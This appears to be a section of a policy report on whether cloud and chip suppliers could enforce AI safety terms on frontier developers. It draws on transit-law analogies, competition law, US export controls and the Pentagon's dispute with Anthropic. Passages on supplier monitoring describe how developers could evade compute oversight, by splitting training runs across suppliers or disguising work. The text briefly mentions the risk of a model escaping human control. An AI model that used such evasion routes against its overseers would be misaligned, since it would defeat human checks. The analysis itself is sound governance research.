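OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* gives the same licence and payment terms. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised their partnership "again". But they had already announced the main change it describes, the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights, in April.

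The two companies replaced a condition about AGI with dates and amounts of money, which are much easier to enforce. A vague safety term in a large supply contract could be replaced in the same way. Whoever stood to lose from it would press for a clearer term at the next negotiation, and that term might have nothing to do with safety.

OpenAI's most formal safety commitments came out of a negotiation with public officials. When it restructured as a more conventional company in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations in its decisions (Fortune, 2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, says that a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent supposedly has the power to halt a model's release. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, but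 Microsoft used that leverage mainly for commercial gains.

### Shares without votes

Owning even a large share of a developer does not guarantee a supplier control, though the supplier might hope to influence the developer from the inside, as Russia influences Mongolia's railway.

| Shareholder and company | Stake | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia in the Ulaanbaatar Railway | 50% | can block decisions that need both owners |
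| Microsoft in OpenAI | about 27% in October 2025 | OpenAI's nonprofit parent formally controls the company |
| Google in Anthropic | about 14% in June 2026 | no ordinary voting rights |
| Amazon in Anthropic | estimated in the mid-to-high teens in June 2026 | no ordinary voting rights |

Google cannot buy a stake like Russia's because its contract with Anthropic caps its holding at 15 per cent, Nolan reports. Its existing shares would not help it in a vote either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "primarily strategic business partners" hold the company's Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them.

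Even voting shares would give a supplier little control over Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. On most other shareholder matters, a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, so the founders could outvote a supplier that held all the rest.

Microsoft once had a little more access to OpenAI's decisions. It could send a non-voting observer to board meetings, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. OpenAI then said it would hold regular meetings with its stakeholders, partly to work together on safety and security. These meetings give Microsoft a chance to raise concerns but no power to require changes.

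A supplier with a veto like Russia's could stop the release of a dangerous model by refusing consent. Bringing an outside evaluator into the company would require the other owner's agreement, which a veto cannot force. A cloud supplier without voting shares would have to negotiate for either right in a contract.

### Four roles for a cloud supplier

Heim and colleagues describe four things a cloud supplier could do to support AI regulation. A supplier could do the same things under a private contract if the customer agreed.

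| Role | What the supplier does | Possible use in a safety term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securer | protects models and data from theft | require strict controls on who can copy a model |
| Record keeper | keeps records of who used how much compute | confirm a developer's report of a large training run |
| Verifier | checks identities, activities and some properties of models | confirm that a required evaluation took place |
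| Enforcer | limits or withdraws access | delay new capacity after a breach |

Suppliers have the clearest commercial interest in the first role. If thieves stole a model from a supplier's data centre, the supplier would have trouble persuading other developers to rent there. Developers want protection too, since a stolen model could help their competitors. A term on physical security or encryption could therefore satisfy premise 4 even if the supplier cared little about the wider dangers of AI.

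The other roles can create a conflict of interest. A supplier that keeps detailed records of a developer's work could learn when the developer's next model is due. A supplier that enforces the rules might be lenient with a developer it owns shares in and strict with one that competes with its own models.

Heim and colleagues also want their scheme to apply to companies that train AI in their own data centres. A law can cover these companies, but a supply contract cannot when the developer is its own supplier. Google, for example, will not threaten to withhold compute from its own researchers, however much leverage it has over Anthropic.

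### What a cloud supplier can observe

A supplier knows who pays the bill, how many chips they use and for how long. It also has basic data on how hard the hardware is working and can measure how much data moves through its network. It is less certain who the customer is if they rent through a reseller or set up a new company to sign the contract.

These records are enough for a rough estimate of the size of a training run. To calculate the compute used, multiply the number of chips by their maximum speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the time they run. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 100,000 of them achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, the total is:

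100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,600,000 ≈ 10²⁶ operations

The bill would show 72 million chip-hours but not how efficiently the chips ran. If the supplier knew only that they ran at 30 to 50 per cent of their maximum speed, it could estimate the total computation at between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Data from the hardware would narrow that range.

The supplier also has to tell training from other work. A traditional large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, constantly exchanging data. Answering users' questions usually takes smaller groups of chips, and the traffic rises and falls with demand. Suppliers can probably learn to tell the two apart, but Heim and colleagues warned that customers might disguise their work.

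Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, makes this harder. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which can look much like answering users. A supplier that counted only traditional training could miss a large part of what made the model more capable.

Splitting the work between suppliers is an even simpler way to avoid detection. If a developer did 60 per cent of a 10²⁶-operation job at one supplier and 40 per cent at another, neither would see a job that large. Anthropic already uses several suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons, so no single supplier can work out its total compute.

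Chip and network data reveal little about safety. They don't show what a developer is trying to teach a model, which data it uses, whether it ran a particular test or what the result was. Two training runs can use the same chips for the same number of hours, one to improve a model's translations and the other to make it better at finding security flaws. To learn more, a supplier needs information from the developer or from someone the developer has given access.

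### Proving that a test took place

Confidential computing could let a developer prove that it ran a test without showing its supplier the model. The developer runs its software in a part of the processor that the data centre's operator cannot read, and the hardware produces a signed record of which software ran. Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that further research might make the technique useful for checking a model's properties.

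The following year, a University of Cambridge team built a small version, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). They put a model and a set of test questions together into such a protected area. This let the developer keep the model secret and the auditor keep the questions secret, while others could check that the result came from that model. The team tried the method on one of Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 models. This shows that the idea works, but it would be much harder to do with a frontier model spread over many chips.

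*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check each other's large AI projects. It proposes six largely independent kinds of check, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Some of the necessary devices did not yet exist, and others still needed serious testing by people trying to break them.

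Cloud suppliers would find some of this easier than governments would, because they already control the buildings and could install monitoring devices without crossing a border. But a government might accept expensive checks to prevent a military threat, whereas a developer could choose a supplier that did not ask for them.

Even with better technology, a signed record can prove that a model scored 90 per cent on a test but not that the test would have revealed a dangerous ability. The supplier would still need someone competent to choose the tests and interpret the results.

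### Three sample terms

The following drafts range from easy to hard to enforce. Each needs clear wording, a way to detect a breach, and a remedy that the supplier would be willing to use.

1. **Report large training runs.** The developer will notify the supplier before any training run expected to exceed 10²⁶ operations, counting work at all suppliers, and will report the total within 30 days of finishing.
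2. **Admit an outside evaluator.** The developer will give an evaluator from an agreed list access to each new frontier model at least 30 days before release. The evaluator will tell the supplier whether it completed the agreed tests.
3. **Do not release an unsafe model.** The developer will not release any model that is unsafe.

The reporting term is fairly clear because it uses a number. It would still have to define a training run, including whether later rounds of reinforcement learning count towards the total. The threshold would also need regular revision. The 100,000 chips in the example above are only about 6 per cent of what OpenAI was probably using at the end of 2025, so the largest developers might have to report often.

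The supplier could compare each report with its own records, but would have to trust the developer about work done elsewhere. If the developer also had to name its other suppliers, an accountant bound to secrecy could add up their figures. Using an accountant would also keep the developer's plans from a supplier that competes with it. A suitable remedy is a fixed payment for each late or false report, since a developer might well believe that the supplier would collect it. No developer would believe that a supplier would shut down a data centre over a late form.

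Reporting takes little effort, but it can make a model safer only if someone is able to act on the report, for instance by sending in the evaluator from the second draft.

That second term needs to define access. An evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product will learn less than one who can also test the model with its safeguards switched off. The contract should list the tests, or say who chooses them. It should also cover models the developer uses only internally, since a model can cause harm before its public release.

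Checking this term is much easier than checking the model itself. The evaluator can confirm that the tests took place without telling the supplier the results, which protects the developer's secrets. The main loophole is that the developer might submit one version and release another. The evaluator could record a digital fingerprint of the tested model, and the developer would have to prove that the released model matched it. Small updates would need their own rule, because even a harmless change would alter the fingerprint.

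If the evaluator did not get access, the supplier could withhold a discount or delay the next block of chips. The supplier should first find out whether anyone else must consent, such as another partner with rights over the model, because a partner's refusal probably stopped the American audit of Mongolia's railway.

Anthropic might readily agree to this term. Mowshowitz concludes from its prospectus that it will accept evaluators working inside the company, but will accept other limits only if they apply to the whole industry. A supplier could therefore buy the term for a small discount, but it would also gain less, since Anthropic would have admitted evaluators anyway. The main benefit would be that Anthropic could not quietly reverse that decision during the contract.

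The third draft fails at the first step because it does not define "unsafe" or specify who decides. Musk's condition about harming humanity has the same flaw. A developer could sign the draft in good faith and then disagree with the supplier about every new model.

Written thresholds would help. In Microsoft's framework, for example, a model poses a high risk if it gives someone with moderate scientific training meaningful help in making and using a known biological or chemical weapon. Experts can at least design a test for that, though they may disagree about what counts as meaningful. Microsoft also lists the risk of a model escaping human control, but has not yet set a threshold for it, even for its own models.

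Suppliers would also struggle to remedy a breach. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies. If it keeps the weights private, one supplier can stop running the model, but others can continue. Requiring the developer to pay compensation might deter a release, but only if the amount was large compared with what the developer expected to earn, and few developers would sign such a contract.

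The third term would work better as an extension of the second. The developer would promise not to release a model until the evaluator had reported, and to wait up to 60 more days if the evaluator found that the model exceeded a written threshold without adequate safeguards. The supplier could check the release date and the evaluator's report without judging the model. The supplier and developer would have to choose the evaluator together, because a supplier with a competing model could profit from a delay.

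## Transit rights, competition law and government orders

Even if a supplier wants a safety term and writes it well, a court may refuse to enforce it or a government may object. Premise 6 (law and governments allow suppliers to impose such terms) holds fairly well for a single supplier in the United States or Europe, because developers have no general right to compute. It is less secure when rival suppliers make the same demand together, or when a government wants the opposite.

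### What the right of transit covers

Landlocked states have a stronger legal position than AI developers. Article 125 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives landlocked states access to the sea and freedom of transit through neighbouring states by all means of transport. The convention defines these as trains, boats, ships and road vehicles, plus porters and pack animals where local conditions require them. Pipelines count only if the landlocked state and the transit state agree, so a landlocked state has no automatic right to import fuel by the cheapest method.

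Article 125 leaves the terms of transit to agreements between the states concerned. The briefing paper *The Law of the Sea and Landlocked States* stresses that landlocked states need to know what to negotiate in these agreements. The transit state may take any measures necessary to protect its legitimate interests. A landlocked state can therefore insist on passage, but not on a particular road or a customs post that stays open at night.

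Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is older and protects every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), coastal or landlocked. Members must let goods in transit use the most convenient international routes, regardless of the goods' origin or owner. They must not delay the goods unnecessarily, and their charges must be reasonable. A government that thinks another has broken these rules can take the case to a WTO panel.

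### Russia's restrictions and the security exception

Ukraine brought such a case against Russia. From 1 January 2016, Russia barred Ukrainian exporters from sending goods to Kazakhstan by any road or rail route across the Ukrainian-Russian border, according to the WTO panel's report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia later extended the ban to goods bound for Kyrgyzstan, which is landlocked, as Kazakhstan is. In *Separating the political from the economic*, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021) try to distinguish the security interests that Russia invoked from the economic considerations behind the restrictions, which is difficult because the same ban can serve both.

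Russia relied on GATT's Article XXI, which lets a government do what it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests during a war or another emergency in international relations. It argued that the panel therefore had no jurisdiction. The panel disagreed, and became the first to interpret the article. It applied three tests:

1. The panel decides for itself whether there was a war or emergency and whether the government acted during it.
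2. The government decides what its essential security interests are, but must do so in good faith.
3. The measures must have a plausible connection to those interests.

Russia passed all three, because its relations with Ukraine had amounted to an emergency since 2014. The panel considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a note in the American Journal of International Law, points out that the panel found no breach of any obligation Ukraine had cited, which is unusual for a WTO dispute.

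A government must therefore justify a security claim, but the right of transit is weakest during a serious conflict, when a landlocked state may need it most. Still, WTO panels in 2022 rejected American security arguments for steel tariffs and for labelling rules on goods from Hong Kong, because they found no emergency. But the WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the case undecided. And a transit state that denies obstructing anyone, as India did in 2015, does not need to invoke the exception.

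### No general right to compute

A developer's right to compute comes almost entirely from its contracts. American law has long let a company choose its customers. In the Colgate case of 1919, the Supreme Court said that a seller who is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly may also announce in advance the circumstances in which it will refuse to sell. A cloud supplier could rely on that principle if it announced that it would not rent large blocks of capacity to developers without outside safety audits.

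The main exception is the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist may have to share something its competitors cannot do without. It began with a transit problem at St Louis, where twenty-four railways met and trains had to cross the Mississippi. Fourteen of the railways jointly owned the Terminal Railroad Association, which had bought both railway bridges, the ferry and the terminals on each bank. In 1912 the Supreme Court ordered the owners to admit any other railway on just and reasonable terms.

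A federal appeals court set out the usual test for the essential facilities doctrine in 1983, in the telephone company MCI's case against AT&T. A plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that competitors cannot practically duplicate it, that the monopolist refused to let them use it, and that sharing it is feasible. But in Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the Supreme Court said it had never recognised the doctrine and declined either to adopt or to reject it. A developer would have trouble winning on this basis today.

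The doctrine would fit compute badly even if courts applied it fully. SpaceX and Google compete with Anthropic, but neither has a monopoly on data centres. TSMC and ASML are much closer to being monopolists, but they have no rival developer to shut out because they do not train models. Nvidia falls between these two groups.

A safety term is also easier to defend than a flat refusal. The St Louis owners had to offer reasonable terms, and they could presumably have required every train to have working brakes. A supplier's terms would be harder to defend if it demanded audits from its customers but exempted its own models.

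European law is somewhat more favourable to companies seeking access. In the Bronner case of 1998, a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company must share only what is indispensable, and that the network was not, because the smaller publisher could still deliver by post or sell through shops. In 2025 the court relaxed this requirement for platforms that a dominant company has built for others to use. Google had refused to let an app for charging electric cars work on Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The court accepted that a real threat to the platform's security could justify such a refusal.

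A cloud is also built for others to use, so the 2025 ruling might help a developer, but only against a dominant supplier. European courts usually presume dominance at a market share of about 50 per cent, and even Amazon is well below that in the worldwide cloud market. But a court might define a narrower market, such as very large clusters of AI chips, and find that a supplier's share is higher.

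### The EU's right to leave a cloud

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to leave their supplier. Suppliers can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if they can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, they may not charge for switching, including for transferring data out.

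These rules weaken premise 2 (developers cannot readily replace a supplier) more than premise 6, because they make it cheaper to reject a supplier's safety term but do not forbid the supplier to propose one. They would also do little for a frontier developer, which could take its model and data to a new supplier but would still have to find 100,000 spare chips, and rewrite its software if those chips were of a different kind. The ban on switching charges does not cover services built mainly for one customer, as a frontier developer's data centre may be. Suppliers may also agree proportionate penalties with customers for ending a fixed-term contract early, so minimum payments like those Anthropic owes Google and Amazon could still be due, at least in part. The Act protects customers in the EU, so it would cover the Paris developer Mistral but probably not Anthropic's American contracts.

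### When rival suppliers ask together

If a developer could escape one supplier's safety term by switching to another supplier, suppliers might agree to impose the same one. American law is much stricter about agreements between competitors than about decisions by one company. Competitors who agree not to deal with someone risk being sued for a group boycott.

A 1961 Supreme Court case about gas heaters closely resembles what compute suppliers would be doing. The American Gas Association tested heaters and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners, a manufacturer, failed to get the seal and alleged that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for its heaters. It also alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Court held that these claims, if true, could amount to an illegal boycott, even though the association's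 stated purpose was safety.

Competitors also cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price because it feared that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Cloud suppliers could expect the same ruling if they argued that developers would be safer with less compute or higher prices.

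The suppliers would have a better defence if they could show that their agreement was a reasonable safety standard. Courts often weigh such a standard's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Their case would be strongest if an independent body wrote the standard, applied it equally to the suppliers' own models and let developers appeal. It would also help if each supplier decided for itself whether to require the standard. The independent body would need protection from capture. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people who voted against approving competing plastic conduit.

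In Europe, companies can defend a restrictive agreement by showing that it brings benefits, that consumers receive a fair share of them, that the restriction is necessary and that substantial competition remains. The fair-share condition creates a different difficulty for safety terms, because they mainly protect the public, many of whom never buy the developer's product. However, the European Commission's 2023 guidelines allow companies to count some wider benefits if the consumers in the market substantially overlap with the people who gain.

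Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies, and those that follow it have a defence against competition lawsuits. Officials used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The voluntary commitments that developers made to the White House in September 2026 show that the government can bring competitors together on safety, but government encouragement does not by itself exempt an agreement from competition law.

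### Export controls

Governments can also give suppliers orders. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which it considers licence applications for some of these chips case by case. The conditions include a limit on the company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau, which may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also check its own customers so that unauthorised users cannot reach the chips remotely.

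This last condition is structured like a safety term, since a buyer gets the chips only if it promises to behave in a certain way afterwards. But its purpose is to keep computing power away from particular users, and it does not cover how carefully anyone tests a model.

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could legally avoid the controls by renting chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions.

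The rule took effect on 19 November. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to a company headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for significant compute is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that also accounts for the size of the numbers a chip works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. OpenAI was probably using more than 2,000 times as many at the end of 2025.

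Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes how BIS tried to close loopholes. BIS counts the capacity of linked data centres together, so a cloud supplier cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the work between them. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived. Suppliers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies operating there.

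BIS controls the rental of compute by attaching a condition to the chip, which applies to each company that handles it. ASML or TSMC would find this very hard to do alone. Nvidia has to consider what its customers' customers will do, because its own exports may depend on it.

### Customer checks

The remote-access rule depends on cloud suppliers knowing who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed such checks in 2023, and the Commerce Department proposed a version in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing it.

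Even if suppliers identified every customer correctly, a rule based on where a developer is headquartered would give developers no incentive to adopt safer practices, because it would cover a Chinese developer that tests its models thoroughly and exempt a careless American one.

### What the controls achieved

The controls made compute harder for Chinese developers to get. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American controls. But nobody can know what DeepSeek would have built without them, and Chinese developers have kept releasing models that trail the leading American ones by months rather than years.

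Suppliers and developers adapted. Nvidia designed the H800, which complied with the 2022 rules because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The United States banned the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. Chinese companies also bought more chips from Huawei and rented computing capacity abroad. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes the gap in the rules that allowed such rentals.

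Others broke the law. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. The remote-access rule is too new for its effects to be known. It could slow Chinese developers considerably, push them towards Huawei and smugglers, or do both.

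The government has also used its position to raise money. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. As in the bargaining example, a party that can ask for money may prefer it to other terms.

These controls are good evidence that a government can restrict access to compute, but not that doing so can make developers safer, because the United States has not offered Chinese developers chips in return for audits or tests.

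### Whether a government is the better counterpart

For a Chinese developer, the United States resembles a transit state more than any company does. Both states have legal authority over access that foreigners need, and both can deny it to everyone from a particular country. A cloud supplier is more like the company that runs a port, which can set fees and turn away a ship but does not decide whether the border stays open. Such a company can also lose the port to the government, as DP World of Dubai did in 2018, when Djibouti's government took over the container terminal it operated and kept it even after arbitrators in London ruled in the company's favour.

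A government's threat is also easier to believe because companies bear much of the cost of carrying it out. When the United States began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use. Governments can also give orders to every supplier at once.

Trade law protects Chinese developers about as poorly as it protected Ukraine's exporters. China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that they were a matter of national security. After the Russian case, a panel could review that defence, but the complaint has not produced a ruling.

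The comparison works much less well for American developers. They are inside the country whose government controls the passage, like an inland province under the same government as the port. If Congress wanted Anthropic to admit an outside evaluator, it could require this by law and would not need to threaten the company's chip supply. Unlike a landlocked country dealing with its neighbour, Anthropic can also sue the government and rely on constitutional rights, as it did in March 2026.

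### The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the AI developer was the supplier rather than the customer. Anthropic had put safety terms into its contracts, and the Pentagon wanted them removed.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under rules that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to accept, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the company refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude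 without the restrictions.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

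The Pentagon's leverage came mostly from the wider ban. Its own agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter, while Anthropic's revenue reached about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost nearly all its compute. No cloud supplier has made a threat nearly that large.

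The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned in a memorandum that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also objected that Anthropic had suggested officials call it for permission if they needed an exception to its limits. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

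Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. It denied that it could interfere with an operation. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see how the military used it. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

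This last point makes the government's fear of sabotage less plausible, but it is also a problem for Anthropic's safety term. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no direct way to check whether they were followed, so it would have had to take compliance largely on trust.

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

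| | Federal court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | a procurement law for national security systems, enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| Main reason | the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism | the Pentagon had enough grounds to see a security risk |
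| Practical effect | sets aside the designation and the ban on contractors' other dealings | lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had abandoned most of its technical case. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and relied instead on a loss of trust. Lin noted that on 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon could choose another supplier, but no law allowed it to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

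The appeals court gave the government's judgement more weight. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that a model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas later wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The opinion held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

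The wording of the two laws may partly explain the difference. The law Lin applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary", a strange description of a company that had offered to help with the handover. The 2018 law refers to risks from any person.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

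If the ruling stands, a compute supplier has reason to choose its safety terms carefully. The Pentagon would probably not object to a term requiring a developer to report large training runs or admit an evaluator. It might object to a term that restricted what the developer's military customers could do with a model, or that delayed by 60 days a model it wanted immediately. The supplier would then risk its own government contracts over a condition that affects the developer's.
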